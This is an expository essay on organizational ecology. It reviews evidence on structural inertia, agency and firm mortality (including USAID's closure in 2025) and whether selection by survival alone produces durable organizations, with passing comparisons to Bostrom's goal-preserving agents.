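Hannan and Freeman listed four core features of an organization: its stated goals, forms of authority, main technology, and marketing strategy (the kinds of clients it serves and how it attracts resources). They treated other features as peripheral. They predicted that changing a core feature raises an organization's hazard rate, the chance that an organization operating at the start of a period ends during it. Any attempt at such a change disrupts reliable performance, at least for a while. Peripheral changes should do little harm and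 may help.

Later researchers separated the effect of being in a new state from the effect of changing to it. Moving to a safer state can still lower an organization's chance of survival if the move itself is risky enough. In a hypothetical example, a magazine has a 4 percent chance of closing each year in print and would have a 2 percent chance online, but has a 20 percent chance of closing in the year it switches. Its chance of surviving nine years is 69 percent if it stays in print and 68 percent if it switches. Switching gives it a better chance only over periods of ten years or more.

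Hannan, Pólos and Carroll, in *Cascading Organizational Change* (2003), explain why the transition can be so dangerous. When one unit changes its rules, the units that answer to it may no longer comply. They then have to adjust, which may put other units out of compliance. In 1920 General Motors adopted a plan that balanced central control with independence for its divisions. Alfred Sloan, who led the company for many years, recalled that nobody could tell from the plan which decisions would stay with the divisions. Managers had to work out product policy, coordination and finance afterwards to fit the new structure.

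While an organization's units are reorganizing, they miss opportunities, which leaves the organization with fewer resources and makes it more likely to fail. The damage is greater if the units depend heavily on one another or are slow to respond. Reorganizing doesn't always lead to failure, since General Motors prospered after its reorganization, so the argument is only about likelihood.

Hannan and his coauthors also gave up the fixed list of four core features, which they said "now seems unfounded". By then, researchers had treated many different features as core. Dobrev, Kim and Carroll (2003) point out in *Shifting Gears, Shifting Niches* that one study classed a new chief executive as a peripheral change, while another classed a new editor-in-chief as a core change. This freedom makes the theory hard to refute, because a researcher who finds no effect can always conclude that the feature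 was peripheral. Defining a core change as one that forces many other changes is an improvement if researchers count the connections between units before they know which organizations failed.

Stated goals came first on the original list, so Hannan and Freeman's theory implies that surviving organizations will tend to have kept their missions. Bostrom also expected agents to keep their final goals, but he thought they would protect them because a future self with other goals would not pursue the present ones. In Hannan and Freeman's theory, nobody has to reason this way or even care about the mission. The March of Dimes survived a change of mission, but the theory allows for some such exceptions, so testing it requires comparing many organizations.

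### The theorem that inertia increases

*The evolution of inertia* (Hannan, Pólos and Carroll, 2004) turned the argument about selection into a formal theorem. Under the theorem, the median level of inertia rises over time in a closed population of organizations, meaning one that no new organizations join.

Imagine 900 organizations founded in the same year. Each has a 3 percent chance of failing in a year without a core change and a 15 percent chance in a year with one. On average, a third of them make a core change once in 20 years, a third once in 5 years, and a third every other year, so their average annual risks of failure are 3.6, 5.4 and 9 percent. After 30 years, about 100 organizations in the first group, 57 in the second and 18 in the third are left. The median rate of core change has fallen from once in 5 years to once in 20, although no organization has become more resistant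 to change.

The result holds only if organizations differ in how much they resist change and those differences last. Otherwise, the survivors of one year would be no more inert than average in the next. Hannan and colleagues therefore define inertia as a persistent resistance to change. The population must also be closed to new organizations, because a steady supply of flexible newcomers could keep the median level of inertia low. Real populations are seldom closed, so the theorem applies most directly to organizations founded at about the same time.

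Most importantly, core change must raise the risk of failure. If it had no effect on that risk, all three groups in the example would shrink at the same rate and the median would not change. If it lowered the risk, selection would favor flexible organizations.

An earlier version, *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change Revisited III* (2002), says more cautiously that the median "presumably" increases. Hannan and colleagues use a form of logic in which general claims are rules with exceptions, so one population in which inertia fell would not refute the theorem. Their second theorem is that selection for inertia is stronger when people cannot foresee a change's consequences. Consequences are harder to foresee in complex organizations whose internal connections are difficult to see. If they are right, selection should favor inertia more strongly among large hospitals than among small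 shops, for example.

Thomas Reydon and Markus Scholz argued that Darwinian principles do not apply to populations of organizations. Denise Dollimore replied that they can apply if researchers properly specify how organizations inherit their traits. The theorem about inertia does not depend on who is right, because it describes a shrinking group of organizations, and the makeup of such a group can change without any member having descendants.

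### Do organizations that change fail more often?

Some evidence for the prediction about core change comes from the American car industry between 1885 and 1981. Dobrev and colleagues treated a shift in a company's technological position in the market as a core change. After controlling for the company's age and size and for crowding in its part of the market, they found that the process of making such a shift raised the risk of failure.

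Another supporting study followed nearly 200 young technology companies in Silicon Valley. Hannan's overview of his work, *Research*, reports that companies that changed the basic premises of their relationship with employees suffered serious disruption and were more likely to fail.

In both industries, though, the companies chose when to change. A company losing money has more reason than a healthy one to look for a new market or a new way of managing people. Its troubles could then explain both the change and any later failure. Researchers can reduce this problem by measuring a company's condition before the change, but they cannot randomly assign companies to reorganize.

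Kelly and Amburgey review earlier tests, which had given mixed results. In a 1986 study of voluntary organizations in Toronto, Jitendra Singh, Robert House and David Tucker found that organizations were more likely to fail after changing their service area or sponsor, but not after changing their goals or structure. In 1990, Heather Haveman found that three kinds of core change raised the risk of failure among savings and loan associations in California, while five had no detectable effect.

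Kelly and Amburgey then studied 136 American airlines from 1962 to 1985, choosing airlines because passengers and regulators put them under strong pressure to be reliable and accountable. They looked at four kinds of change: adding a second kind of business, such as mail or freight alongside passengers, dropping all but one kind, buying subsidiaries, and selling them. They counted 89 such changes and 62 failures, and none of the four kinds of change had a significant effect on the risk of failure.

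This counts against the theory, but less than it may seem to. Two of the four estimated effects were increases in risk and two were decreases, and with so few events the study could easily have missed a real effect. Some of the changes may also have been minor. For example, an airline can start carrying mail in the hold of its passenger planes without reorganizing much.

The study also tested how airlines responded to a shock in October 1978, when the United States ended federal control over fares and over which airlines could enter the industry. Kelly and Amburgey expected airlines to change their strategies more often afterwards. Instead, three of the four kinds of change became less likely, although the result for changes in what an airline carried disappeared once they accounted for earlier changes. They considered this inconsistent with inertia theory. That reading is debatable, because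 Hannan and Freeman had defined inertia as changing more slowly than one's surroundings, as the airlines appear to have done.

Airlines that had made one kind of change were more likely to make the same kind again, a pattern Kelly and Amburgey called momentum. An organization's fixed habits can apparently include repeated changes, such as buying other companies.

In the Toronto, California and airline studies together, 5 of 16 kinds of core change were associated with a higher risk of failure, and none with a significantly lower one. Core change therefore seems dangerous in some circumstances, whereas Hannan and Freeman predicted that it would be dangerous in general. Hannan and Dobrev, each writing with coauthors, say that most studies in the wider literature support the prediction. They are closely involved in this research program, but they also had many more studies to draw on. Still,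 the Toronto organizations that changed their goals were no more likely to fail, and goals are the core feature most relevant to the comparison with Bostrom's agents.

### Do organizations become more rigid with age?

Hannan and Freeman expected older organizations to be more inert. Selection alone could produce this pattern, because flexible organizations in an older cohort have had more time to fail. But each organization might also become more inert as it ages.

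*Age-Related Structural Inertia* (Le Mens, Hannan and Pólos, 2015) suggests how organizations could become more resistant to change as they age. It assumes that people resist changing an arrangement more strongly the longer they have lived with it. Everyone in a new organization is a newcomer. If a randomly chosen fifth of the members are replaced each year, average tenure will be about 2.7 years after five years and 3.6 years after ten, and turnover will keep it below 4 years. But as members become more resistant, the organization changes more slowly, which gives them more time to get used to its arrangements.

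Le Mens and his coauthors represent an organization as a list of features and measure change by the number of features that differ from one period to the next. An organization shows age-related inertia if the greatest change it could make in one period shrinks as it ages. Researchers can rarely observe what an organization could change, only what it does change, and it may change little because its current features work well. Le Mens and his coauthors applied their approach to biotechnology firms, using the citations in each firm's patents to locate its inventions relative to one another, and found that older firms moved more slowly. However, patents show what a firm invents and only indirectly how it is organized.

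Other studies have produced conflicting results about age. Singh, Tucker and Agnes Meinhard studied voluntary organizations in Toronto, and Joel Baum studied 756 day care centers there. In both studies, core change became more likely as organizations got older. Kelly and Amburgey noted that these were relatively new types of organization, so even the oldest were not very old. Among the airlines, older companies were less likely to make two of the four kinds of change.

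Freeman, Carroll and Hannan found in 1983 that organizations also become less likely to fail as they age, and many later studies found the same. But in 1994 David Barron, Elizabeth West and Hannan showed that the risk of failure rises with age after controlling for changes in size. Older organizations may therefore last longer because they have grown. Inertia could explain the increase in risk if old organizations fail to keep up with changes around them, but so could anything else that weakens an organization over time.

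### Adaptation and crowding among federal agencies

Most tests of ecological theories have used businesses and other private organizations. Boin and colleagues instead studied 142 independent agencies of the American federal government between 1933 and 2011. They compared each agency's official statement of purpose in the *United States Government Manual* from year to year and counted the additions and removals. Forty-two agencies never changed their mission, while 13 changed it at least 20 times. By the end of 2011, 74 of the 142 no longer existed as separate agencies.

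Changing an agency's mission did not significantly affect its chance of survival. This is a problem both for people who think agencies must adapt to survive and for organizational ecologists who think they should stay as they are.

The timing of a change relative to legislation seemed to matter. Agencies that changed their mission in the year before Congress passed a law affecting them had 7.4 times the usual hazard of termination. When Boin and colleagues looked two years ahead instead of one, the figure was 4.1. In that second analysis, agencies that changed their mission two years after a law had about an eighth of the usual hazard. Boin and colleagues call the early changes proactive and the later ones reactive, and they conclude that agencies do better to wait for instructions. An agency that changes its mission unprompted may draw political attention and seem troubled.

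An agency may also have changed its mission because it was already in danger, in which case the change didn't cause its termination. Officials who hear that Congress is unhappy with them might rewrite their statement of purpose to try to head off a law, fail to prevent it, and then lose their agency. Boin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure political support directly. Proactive changes were also rare, at about 1 percent of the 4,885 yearly observations, so the estimates depend on the fate of only a few agencies. The finding is a reason to doubt that adapting early protects an agency, but it is not good evidence that it leads to termination.

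An agency's survival may also depend on how many others there are. *Explaining the survival of public organizations* (van Witteloostuijn, Boin and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea, called density dependence, on the same 142 agencies. Hannan developed it in the 1980s to explain how the number of organizations in a population affects the rates at which they open and fail. If the first restaurant in a suburb does well, others open to share the demand it has revealed. At this stage, new restaurants improve one another's prospects. But once the suburb has as many restaurants as its diners can support, a number ecologists call its carrying capacity, each new one makes the others more likely to close. The risk of failure therefore falls at first as the number of restaurants grows, and then rises.

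Carrying capacity can change too. A recession may leave too many restaurants in a suburb even if no new ones have opened. An organization founded in a crowded field may also start with fewer or poorer resources and carry this disadvantage for years.

Van Witteloostuijn and colleagues argue that government agencies compete for money from the federal budget and for support from politicians, even though they do not compete for customers as restaurants do and many have no rival in their own field. They found that density, the number of agencies, affected survival, and that accounting for it improved explanations based on an agency's design and changes of mission. An agency's chances of survival can therefore get worse even if its work, leaders and mission stay the same. Density dependence cannot predict which agencies will close, only that more will close when there are too many for the available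 resources.

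## How long agencies, firms and charities actually last

Organizational ecology predicts which organizations are more likely to close, but gives little indication of how many do. Many political scientists assumed that almost no government agencies closed. Theodore Lowi, for example, wrote that an agency's resources help it survive and that its prospects improve the longer it lasts.

In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), Herbert Kaufman compared the federal agencies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973. He found that 27 of the earlier group, about 15 percent, no longer existed. At that rate, an agency had roughly a 1 in 300 chance of ending in any given year.

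Kaufman's method missed any agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973, and there were many. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) traced 63 federal organizations that started during Franklin Roosevelt's first term, between 1933 and 1936. Just over half lasted 12 years or less, so about 34 opened and closed between Kaufman's two dates. Kaufman also looked only at agencies inside executive departments, many of which did work that any government needs. He admitted that his selection favored continuity.

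Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, avoided the problem of the missing agencies by using the *United States Government Manual* to list the agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and recording when each one ended. He left out advisory bodies and research institutions. By the end of 1997, 251 of the 426 agencies had ended, which is 59 percent, although the paper gives 62 percent.

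Across Lewis's 6,550 yearly observations of these agencies, about 3.8 percent ended in an average year, more than ten times Kaufman's rate. At that rate, half of any group of agencies would be gone in 18 years. But Lewis's list excludes agencies founded before 1946, which may last longer, partly because more of them are based on laws passed by Congress. The rate for the whole government is probably between Lewis's figure and Kaufman's.

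### What counts as a death

In 1995 a new Republican majority in Congress ended two science agencies in the Interior Department. The Bureau of Mines lost its staff and most of its functions, and more than 1,200 people were out of work within three months. Most of the National Biological Service's staff and work moved to the United States Geological Survey, which the Republicans had also wanted to abolish.

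Lewis considers an agency to have ended if it disappears with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all change, even if many of the same people carry on. He doesn't count a change of name alone, or a move of the whole agency to another department. He acknowledges that the federal government rarely gives up an activity once Congress has authorized it. For example, when Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created the Surface Transportation Board to do the remaining work.

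The death rate of organizations can vary several-fold depending on what counts as a death. Glor (2013), *Do innovative organisations survive longer than non-innovative organisations?*, gives examples in a review of 33 studies of organizational mortality. Guy Peters and Brian Hogwood found 2,245 changes to American federal organizations between 1933 and 1982. About 14 percent were outright terminations, and in another 49 percent one organization succeeded another. Counting only terminations gives about 314 deaths, but Glor also counts successions and gets 1,414. A study of American trade associations found that 10.6 percent had disbanded over 83 years, but the figure rises to 32.7 percent if it includes those that merged, changed into something else or dropped out of the records.

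In the most extreme case, all 49 departments that the colonial government of the Canadas had set up since 1841 were gone by 1867, when the new Dominion of Canada replaced it. But the Dominion took on the entire staff and re-created nearly all the departments that still existed in 1867.

Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017), in *Organizational Demography*, trace the disagreement to what researchers want to know. Those who study how politicians control the government may treat even a change of name as the end of one organization and the start of another, while those who study how institutions develop see it as adaptation. To the latter group, the Tennessee Valley Authority is a single organization that began with flood control and hydroelectric dams and was running nuclear power stations fifty years later. The three suggest recording every such change as a "transition", so that researchers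 can decide afterwards which ones to count.

An organization, its members' jobs and its work can each survive without the others. The National Biological Service's biologists kept their jobs and much of their work when they moved to the Geological Survey. If they defended the Service out of self-interest, they had less reason to fight than the staff of the Bureau of Mines. Organizations can therefore die often even if their members strongly resist losing jobs or programs.

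### When agencies are most at risk

Lewis found that political turnover was one of the main causes of termination. An agency's risk of termination at any given time was about 67 percent higher when the president came from a different party than the president in office when it was created. The risk was about twice as high when one party controlled both the presidency and Congress, because an agency's defenders then had no branch of government from which to protect it. The risk more than tripled when an agency created under one party's full control later came under the other party's full control. Agencies that Congress created were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action.

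In 1953, Dwight Eisenhower's agriculture secretary, Ezra Taft Benson, abolished the Bureau of Agricultural Economics and gave its functions to two other agencies. The bureau's forecasts of cotton prices had annoyed members of Congress, and the conservative Farm Bureau Federation had long opposed it. Its opponents gained the power to act only after the 1952 election.

War raised the hazard rate for agency termination about two and a half times, which Lewis attributes to presidents reorganizing the government to fight. Many of those terminations probably had little to do with anyone wanting an agency's work to stop.

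The New Deal organizations complicate this account, because Democrats closed most of them. Only 16 of the 63 still existed in 2007. Of those that had ended, 83 percent had done so under a Democratic president and Congress. This is partly because Democrats held both until 1947, so any organization closed before then was closed under them, but they could have kept these organizations open. The relief organizations, created to address poverty and unemployment during the Depression, lasted 8 years on average, compared with 31 for the rest. Boin and colleagues think these organizations lost their purpose once those problems eased. If so, closing them was the right choice under mission reasoning, but the politicians who had created them made that choice, not the people running them.

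Lowi's other claim, that agencies become safer with age, implies that the risk is highest at the start. In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) proposed a model in which the hazard rate starts at zero, rises and then falls. A politician who creates an agency does not know whether it will be competent or do what she wants, and she learns mainly from rare events such as scandals and disasters. Closing the agency is expensive and nearly impossible to reverse, so she waits until the evidence against it is strong. The rate starts at zero because there is nothing yet to learn from. It rises as scandals and disasters expose bad agencies, then falls because most of the agencies that remain have good records, and an agency that fails rarely enough is never closed.

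Carpenter and Lewis tested whether the risk of termination rises and then falls with age, using a revised version of Lewis's data that left out agencies meant to be temporary. Of the remaining 398 agencies, 227 had ended, and the hazard rate peaked at about five years. When they estimated the risk separately for each year of age, the odds of termination were about twice as high in the fifth year as in the first, though this difference is only borderline statistically significant. The odds were as high in the second, eighteenth and nineteenth years as in the fifth. These results are evidence against a risk that is highest at birth and falls steadily, but they fit the model's smooth rise and fall only roughly.

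According to Glor, the death rate also peaked at age five outside government, among voluntary social service organizations in Toronto. A group's death rate can fall with age even if no individual organization becomes safer, because the frailest ones die first.

Carpenter and Lewis found that agencies were more likely to be closed when the government's budget balance was higher, although politicians usually say they are closing an agency to save money. They estimated that the hazard rate of closure was about 50 percent higher when the balance was $100 billion higher (in 1995 dollars). They argue that closing an agency costs money at first, for severance pay, relocation and concessions to legislators who object, while the government often has to go on paying for the work. In 1996 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary told Congress that most of her department's programs would continue even if Congress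 abolished the department. She cited a Congressional Budget Office study of an earlier proposal, which had estimated that eliminating her office and staff would save only $3.5 million. Of the later studies that Kuipers and colleagues reviewed, one found instead that budget pressure made termination more likely, and two found no significant effect.

### Companies that disappear without failing

*The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) analyzed more than 25,000 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. It found that about half of any group of companies disappears within roughly ten years, regardless of industry, and that a company listed for forty years is about as likely to disappear in the next year as one listed for five.

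The exact half-life depends on how one treats the companies still trading in 2009. Using only companies that both appeared and disappeared during the period gives about 7 years, which is too short because it leaves out the longest-lived. Including the others gives a constant annual hazard rate of 5.8 percent, or a half-life of about 12 years. The constant rate is an approximation, because fewer companies than expected disappeared in their first few years and more seem to have lasted a very long time. A company's age in this study is the time since it entered the database, so a family firm that had traded for a century before joining the stock market would start at age zero.

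Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45 percent of these companies' disappearances, and bankruptcy and liquidation together for only 8 percent. An acquired company may keep its factories, brands and most of its workers. This complicates the claim by Kuipers and colleagues that scholars of business have little trouble defining an organization's death, since a company is either in business or it is not.

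The British record is similar. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Corporate Darwinism* (2021) summarizes a study by Geoff Meeks and Geoffrey Whittington, who followed 1,513 companies listed in London in 1948. Only 19 were still independent and listed in 2018. About half of the remaining companies disappeared in each decade, except just after the Second World War, when controls on takeovers helped more of them survive. Takeovers caused 83 percent of the deaths that Meeks and Whittington recorded.

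In a takeover, shareholders normally receive a price they are willing to accept. If a company's final goal is to make money for its owners, selling it can serve that goal better than keeping it independent. The company would then have no instrumental reason to resist, although its managers might have their own reasons.

### Do agencies die more often than firms and charities?

Glor compared 21 populations of organizations after removing studies she considered unrepresentative. To her surprise, death rates were highest in government, at up to 1.3 percent a year, compared with up to 0.9 percent among private firms and up to 0.5 percent among nonprofits.

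This ranking is unreliable because she calculated the rates by dividing the deaths by the total number of organizations and then by the number of years in the study, as if every organization had existed for the whole period. For the agencies that Carpenter and Lewis studied, this gives 1.1 percent a year, while dividing the same 227 deaths by the 6,299 yearly observations of living agencies gives 3.6 percent. The method understates the rate most where many organizations started late or died early, so it can put the sectors in the wrong order. The average of 1.5 percent a year that Kuipers and colleagues give for public organizations has the same weakness. Their other average, that 54 percent of the organizations ended during the periods studied, does not depend on this calculation.

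Glor's sample of private firms was also odd, since four of the six studies were of newspapers. Yearly hazard rates were 5 to 6 percent for listed companies in North America and just under 4 percent for American federal agencies. The definitions of death differ, but these figures give no reason to think agencies are more fragile than firms.

The evidence on charities is thinner. Most of the nonprofits that Glor kept in her analysis were labor unions, trade associations and credit unions, whose members join largely for their own benefit. The Toronto social service organizations are closer to what most people mean by a charity, and even by her method they died at 2.5 percent a year. She excluded them as an outlier because the study was short and covered organizations that had recently changed. Her figures therefore don't show that charities are unusually long-lived.

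*Death of International Organizations* (2020), by the Cambridge political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, found that more than a third of the international organizations governments had set up since 1815 had ended by 2015, though these bodies too have a reputation for permanence. In later work she found that outside shocks were a leading immediate cause, and that new organizations and those with few member states were the most likely to end.

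### Does size protect an organization?

Lewis found no clear sign that large agencies are harder to close, though political scientists have generally expected them to be, because they have more employees and clients to defend them. He measured size first by whether an agency had its own line in the federal budget and then by the size of its budget, and neither measure had a significant effect in most of his tests. Carpenter and Lewis got the same result. Both measures are crude, since a budget line can be for a large sum or a small one and many agencies had no separate budget figure. The tests could easily have missed a modest benefit from size.

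Size does seem to help elsewhere. Small American credit unions were much more likely to disappear than large ones, according to a study that Glor reviewed. Most of the 19 British companies that lasted from 1948 to 2018 were already large at the start, which made them harder to buy. Tesco was an exception: it was relatively small in 1948 and later became a very large retailer.

Eight of those 19 grew more slowly than the British economy over the seventy years, and Cambridge Judge Business School reports the researchers' view that growth was not necessary for survival. A company that grows slowly can still be safe because it is already big or because no buyer wants it.

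The advantages of size probably depend on who can end the organization. A bidder has to find the money to buy a large company, and an international body with a hundred members can lose one without collapsing. A hostile president and Congress face no such obstacle to closing an agency, and a large budget may make it a more attractive target.

### The closure of USAID and other agencies since 2025

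The United States Agency for International Development (USAID) had most of the things that are supposed to protect an agency. John F. Kennedy created it in 1961, and a 1998 law recognized it as an agency in its own right. It had more than 10,000 staff, and charities, contractors and farmers earned money from its programs. The federal deficit was also very large, which should have discouraged closures if Carpenter and Lewis are right.

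USAID was nevertheless in the position Lewis had identified as the most dangerous, because Democrats had controlled the presidency and Congress when Kennedy created it, and Republicans controlled both when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Trump froze foreign development aid on his first day. In March, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government was canceling 83 percent of USAID's programs, about 5,200 contracts, and that the State Department would run the roughly 1,000 that remained. USAID stopped delivering aid on July 1, and nearly all its staff lost their jobs.

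Under Lewis's definition, the end of USAID resembles that of the National Biological Service, because another body took over part of its work. But most of the work stopped, so in substance it was closer to the end of the Bureau of Mines. Congress had passed no act abolishing USAID when it ceased to operate, so a researcher who waited for one would have counted the agency as surviving even though it had almost no staff. Carpenter and Lewis considered such cases but left them out, arguing that they were rare and often came shortly before a formal termination.

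Employees' unions, contractors and aid groups sued. In March 2025 the Supreme Court declined to block an order requiring the government to pay aid groups and contractors for work they had already done. Later that month a federal judge found that the dismantling of the agency had probably violated the Constitution, but an appeals court suspended his order within days. The lawsuits won money and some delay but did not save the agency.

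Resistance was more successful at the Institute of Museum and Library Services, a small agency that Trump ordered cut to the legal minimum in March 2025. A group of states whose libraries depended on its grants sued and won in November, and the institute restored the canceled grants the next month. The states had the lawyers and the legal standing to defend a program that Congress had funded.

The Department of Education is an intermediate case. Only Congress can abolish it, but the administration dismissed much of its staff in 2025, and the Supreme Court let the dismissals go ahead while the lawsuit continued. That November, the department announced agreements for the Labor Department and others to run many of its programs.

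Congress created the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, a private nonprofit, in 1967 to pass federal money to radio and television stations. The corporation lost its funding in July 2025, when Congress withdrew about $1.1 billion. Its board could have kept the corporation as a shell in the hope that a later Congress would restore the money, but voted in January 2026 to dissolve it.

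## Whether selection by itself produces survival and growth

The agencies in Washington today are the ones that lasted, while others, such as the Bureau of Mines and the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, no longer exist. The
survivors alone can't show that agencies in general are good at lasting, or that they try to last. Saying that some agencies have lasted, that agencies generally last, and that they try to last are three different claims, and each needs different evidence.

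One claim about selection is that surviving organizations tend to have traits that favor survival. This is close to a truism, but an organization can also survive by luck. Another claim is that survivors act to protect themselves, which follows only if organizations behave differently and those differences affect how long they last. A chess club that meets for free in a member's kitchen may outlive a dozen others even though nobody acts to defend it. The most ambitious claim is that survivors grow. For selection to produce growth, being large must lower an organization's hazard rate by more than the process of growing raises it.

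### Sorting without change

The saving and spending charities showed that selection can change a population without changing any of its members. A wider gap between the two halves makes the effect easier to measure. Suppose that half of 1,000 new organizations have a 2 percent chance of ending each year and half have a 20 percent chance. After ten years about 462 remain, and 88 percent of them come from the lower-risk half. The average yearly chance of ending has fallen from 11 percent to about 4 percent.

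The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, gives the size of this effect for any trait:

change in average z = Cov(w, z) / W + E(w × Δz) / W

Here z is the trait, w is an organization's chance of surviving the year, and W is the average of w. (In biology, w also counts offspring.) The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if organizations with more of the trait are more likely to survive. E means the average over organizations, and Δz is the change in the trait within one organization during the year. The equation splits the total change into a part due to sorting and a part due to organizations changing.

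To apply it to the example, let z be the hazard rate. Each organization's hazard rate differs from the average of 0.11 by 0.09, and its chance of survival differs from the average of 0.89 by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the covariance is −0.0081. Dividing by 0.89 gives −0.0091, so sorting lowers the average hazard rate from 11 percent to about 10.1 percent in the first year. The other term is zero because no organization changes. If every organization's hazard rate instead rose by one percentage point a year, that term would be +0.01, and the average would rise slightly despite the sorting.

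Sorting also has less effect over time. By the eleventh year most of the fragile organizations have gone, so less variation is left and the average falls by only 0.35 percentage points. It can never fall below 2 percent, the lowest rate any organization had at the start.

The equation is an accounting identity that holds for any trait, so it cannot be used to determine whether survivors defend themselves. Suppose that organizations lobby for their survival mainly when they feel threatened, so that 60 percent of the fragile ones lobby and only 10 percent of the durable ones do, and that lobbying has no effect on survival. Sorting then makes the population more durable over the ten years, while the share of organizations that lobby falls from 35 percent to 16 percent.

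### How luck can pass for skill

In 1991 the management scholar Daniel Levinthal showed that organizations can appear to become less likely to fail as they age, even if they all start out the same. He modeled an organization's capital as a random walk, which rises or falls by chance at each step, and the organization fails when its capital runs out.

In a simple model, a thousand identical firms start with 3 units of capital each. Every year each firm gains or loses one unit with equal chances, and it fails if its capital reaches zero. No firm can fail in the first two years. In the third year, about 125 of them fail, or 12.5 percent. In the twenty-first year, about 20 of the remaining 497 fail, or 4 percent. The survivors have also grown. Gains and losses balance on average, so there are still about 3,000 units in total, but only 477 firms now hold them, an average of 6.3 each. Someone who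 interviewed the managers of these firms would hear about two decades of growth and increasing security, and might credit the way the firms were run for a result that chance produced.

The survivors did nothing to make themselves safer, but they are safer than they were, because a firm with six units can withstand a longer run of losses than a firm with three.

The two explanations make different predictions. In a random walk, the risk of failure depends only on capital, so an old firm is no safer than a young one with the same amount. If lasting differences between firms were responsible, the old firm would usually be safer, because most of the fragile firms of its generation would already have failed. Barron, West and Hannan found that risk rises with age when size is held constant. To the extent that size is a fair stand-in for capital, this counts against lasting differences as the whole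 explanation. It does not fit a pure random walk either, since something must be making older organizations worse off.

Herbert Kaufman's count of federal agencies had made them look almost immortal, but his book *Time, Chance, and Organizations* (1985) focused on chance. In an endorsement on the bookseller AbeBooks, David Rosenbloom of American University says Kaufman treats randomness, rather than rationality, as the key factor in survival. The evidence on agencies partly supports this, since their survival depends heavily on who wins the next election, which no agency can choose. But it also depends on whether Congress or the president created the agency, which is a design choice.

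*Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences* argues that random variation is a simple explanation for several patterns that researchers have credited to systematic causes, and proposes a "random school of thought". Chance is a good starting assumption for studying survivors. Under that assumption, a long life and a record of growth are not enough to show that an organization protects itself, though it may still do so.

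### Selection without offspring

Biologists usually explain adaptation by selection among individuals that reproduce, but most organizations have no offspring in any obvious sense. The Gaia hypothesis, which holds that life and the Earth together form a self-regulating system, faces the same difficulty. Richard Dawkins objected that there is only one Earth and it has no daughter planets, so it cannot have evolved to regulate anything.

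The biologist W. Ford Doolittle proposed that selection could act on things that do not reproduce, if some last longer than others. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) quotes the simplest version of this "selection by survival": "Natural selection in a contracting population of non-reproducing, non-competing, individuals". The thousand organizations in the sorting example are such a population.

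Arthur and Nicholson (2019), in *Selection Principles for Gaia*, tested the idea on simulated ecosystems. Each of 1,000 runs started with 500 individuals divided among a fixed number of species, and no new species could arise. Chance fluctuations in births and deaths wiped out many ecosystems. Among those that remained, the average population, number of important species and habitability of the environment all rose over time. The averages rose because the ecosystems with low values had mostly died out, a reason Arthur and Nicholson call "trivial".

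Arthur and Nicholson later reduced the idea to a game in *Does Gaia Play Dice?* (2024). Each die stays on the table for as many steps as the number it shows. With ordinary dice, the average is 3.5 at the start. By the fourth step only the fours, fives and sixes are left, and the average is 5. For dice with M faces, the average at step t is (M + t) / 2. No die changes its number, so the average rises only because it leaves out the dice that have been removed.

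For a single system to improve, new species also had to appear. When Arthur and Nicholson allowed this in their ecosystems, most runs lasted to the end, and population and diversity slowly rose. New species periodically upset an established community, and the next community formed from the remaining species. Larger communities usually left more species behind, so their successors tended to be even larger and more stable.

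In the dice game's counterpart to this, a player keeps rolling one die, waiting after each roll for as many steps as the die shows. The die gains a face whenever it lands on its highest number. By Arthur and Nicholson's formula, the expected number showing is about 4.3 after 36 steps and about 40 after 36,000. Progress is slow because a higher roll means a longer wait for the next one.

### What it takes to build up an adaptation

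Arthur generalizes from such cases to three conditions for what he calls cumulative selection. A system's features must vary at random over time, and some of its states must last longer than others. Each new state must also last about as long as the ones just before it, so that the system keeps most of what it has gained. Natural selection among reproducing animals meets these conditions, but a single system with no offspring can also meet them.

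Beads falling through finer and finer meshes do not meet these conditions. Only the smallest beads reach the bottom, but no bead changes size on the way. Arthur classes the simplest form of selection by survival with this kind of sorting.

The difference matters most when survival depends on getting many things right at once. Arthur borrows Dawkins's example of a lock with 23 wheels, each showing one of 26 letters. Someone who spun all the wheels at random once a second would need about 10²⁵ years on average to hit a given phrase. If they could keep each correct letter and spin only the other wheels, they would need about ten minutes by Arthur's worst-case estimate. Adding more locks hardly helps, since a billion people making a billion random attempts each could expect to find a phrase of only about 12 letters.

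The arithmetic of the lock also applies to organizations. Suppose a very durable charity needs the right choice on ten matters, such as its legal form and how it raises money, with four options for each. There are about a million combinations, so if founders chose at random, it would take roughly a million charities to produce one with every choice right. A charity that could test each choice separately and keep the good ones would need at most 40 attempts, four for each matter. Filtering can therefore explain why survivors share one or two useful traits, such as large reserves, much better than it can explain an elaborate system of self-defense.

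*How Information Evolves* (Adler, 2026) concludes that differences in persistence are enough to produce an evolutionary search, without anything having to copy itself. In its simulations, strings of the letters A, B and C join at random, some last much longer than others, and new letters keep arriving. Long-lasting strings become common, so they take part in more of the new combinations.

Adler's disagreement with Arthur is smaller than it looks, because lasting strings serve as building blocks, which is a form of memory. Adler also set each string's lifetime in advance: ABCABA lasted 100 generations, ABA and ABC 50, AB and BC 30, and all others one. These lifetimes provided convenient intermediate steps toward the longest-lasting string, which organizations do not necessarily have.

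### Do organizations keep what works?

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) argues that people invoke evolution too readily. Strong cumulative selection needs faithful inheritance, a continuing supply of new variation, frequent births that make up a large part of the population, and a link between trait and success that persists over many generations.

Most organizations fall short on several of these. Some copy themselves faithfully, as when a restaurant chain opens new branches from the same manual. But head office usually decides where to open branches and what the manual contains, so the longest-lasting branches do not necessarily leave the most descendants. The polio foundation's leadership likewise planned the spread of its county chapters. Employees who leave to start a rival firm take habits with them, but they often leave because they want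 to do things differently.

Turnover is also slow. At the rate Lewis found for federal agencies, half of any group is gone in 18 years, so there has been time for only four or five halvings since the Second World War. But what an agency learned often survives its end, because a successor takes over some of its staff or work.

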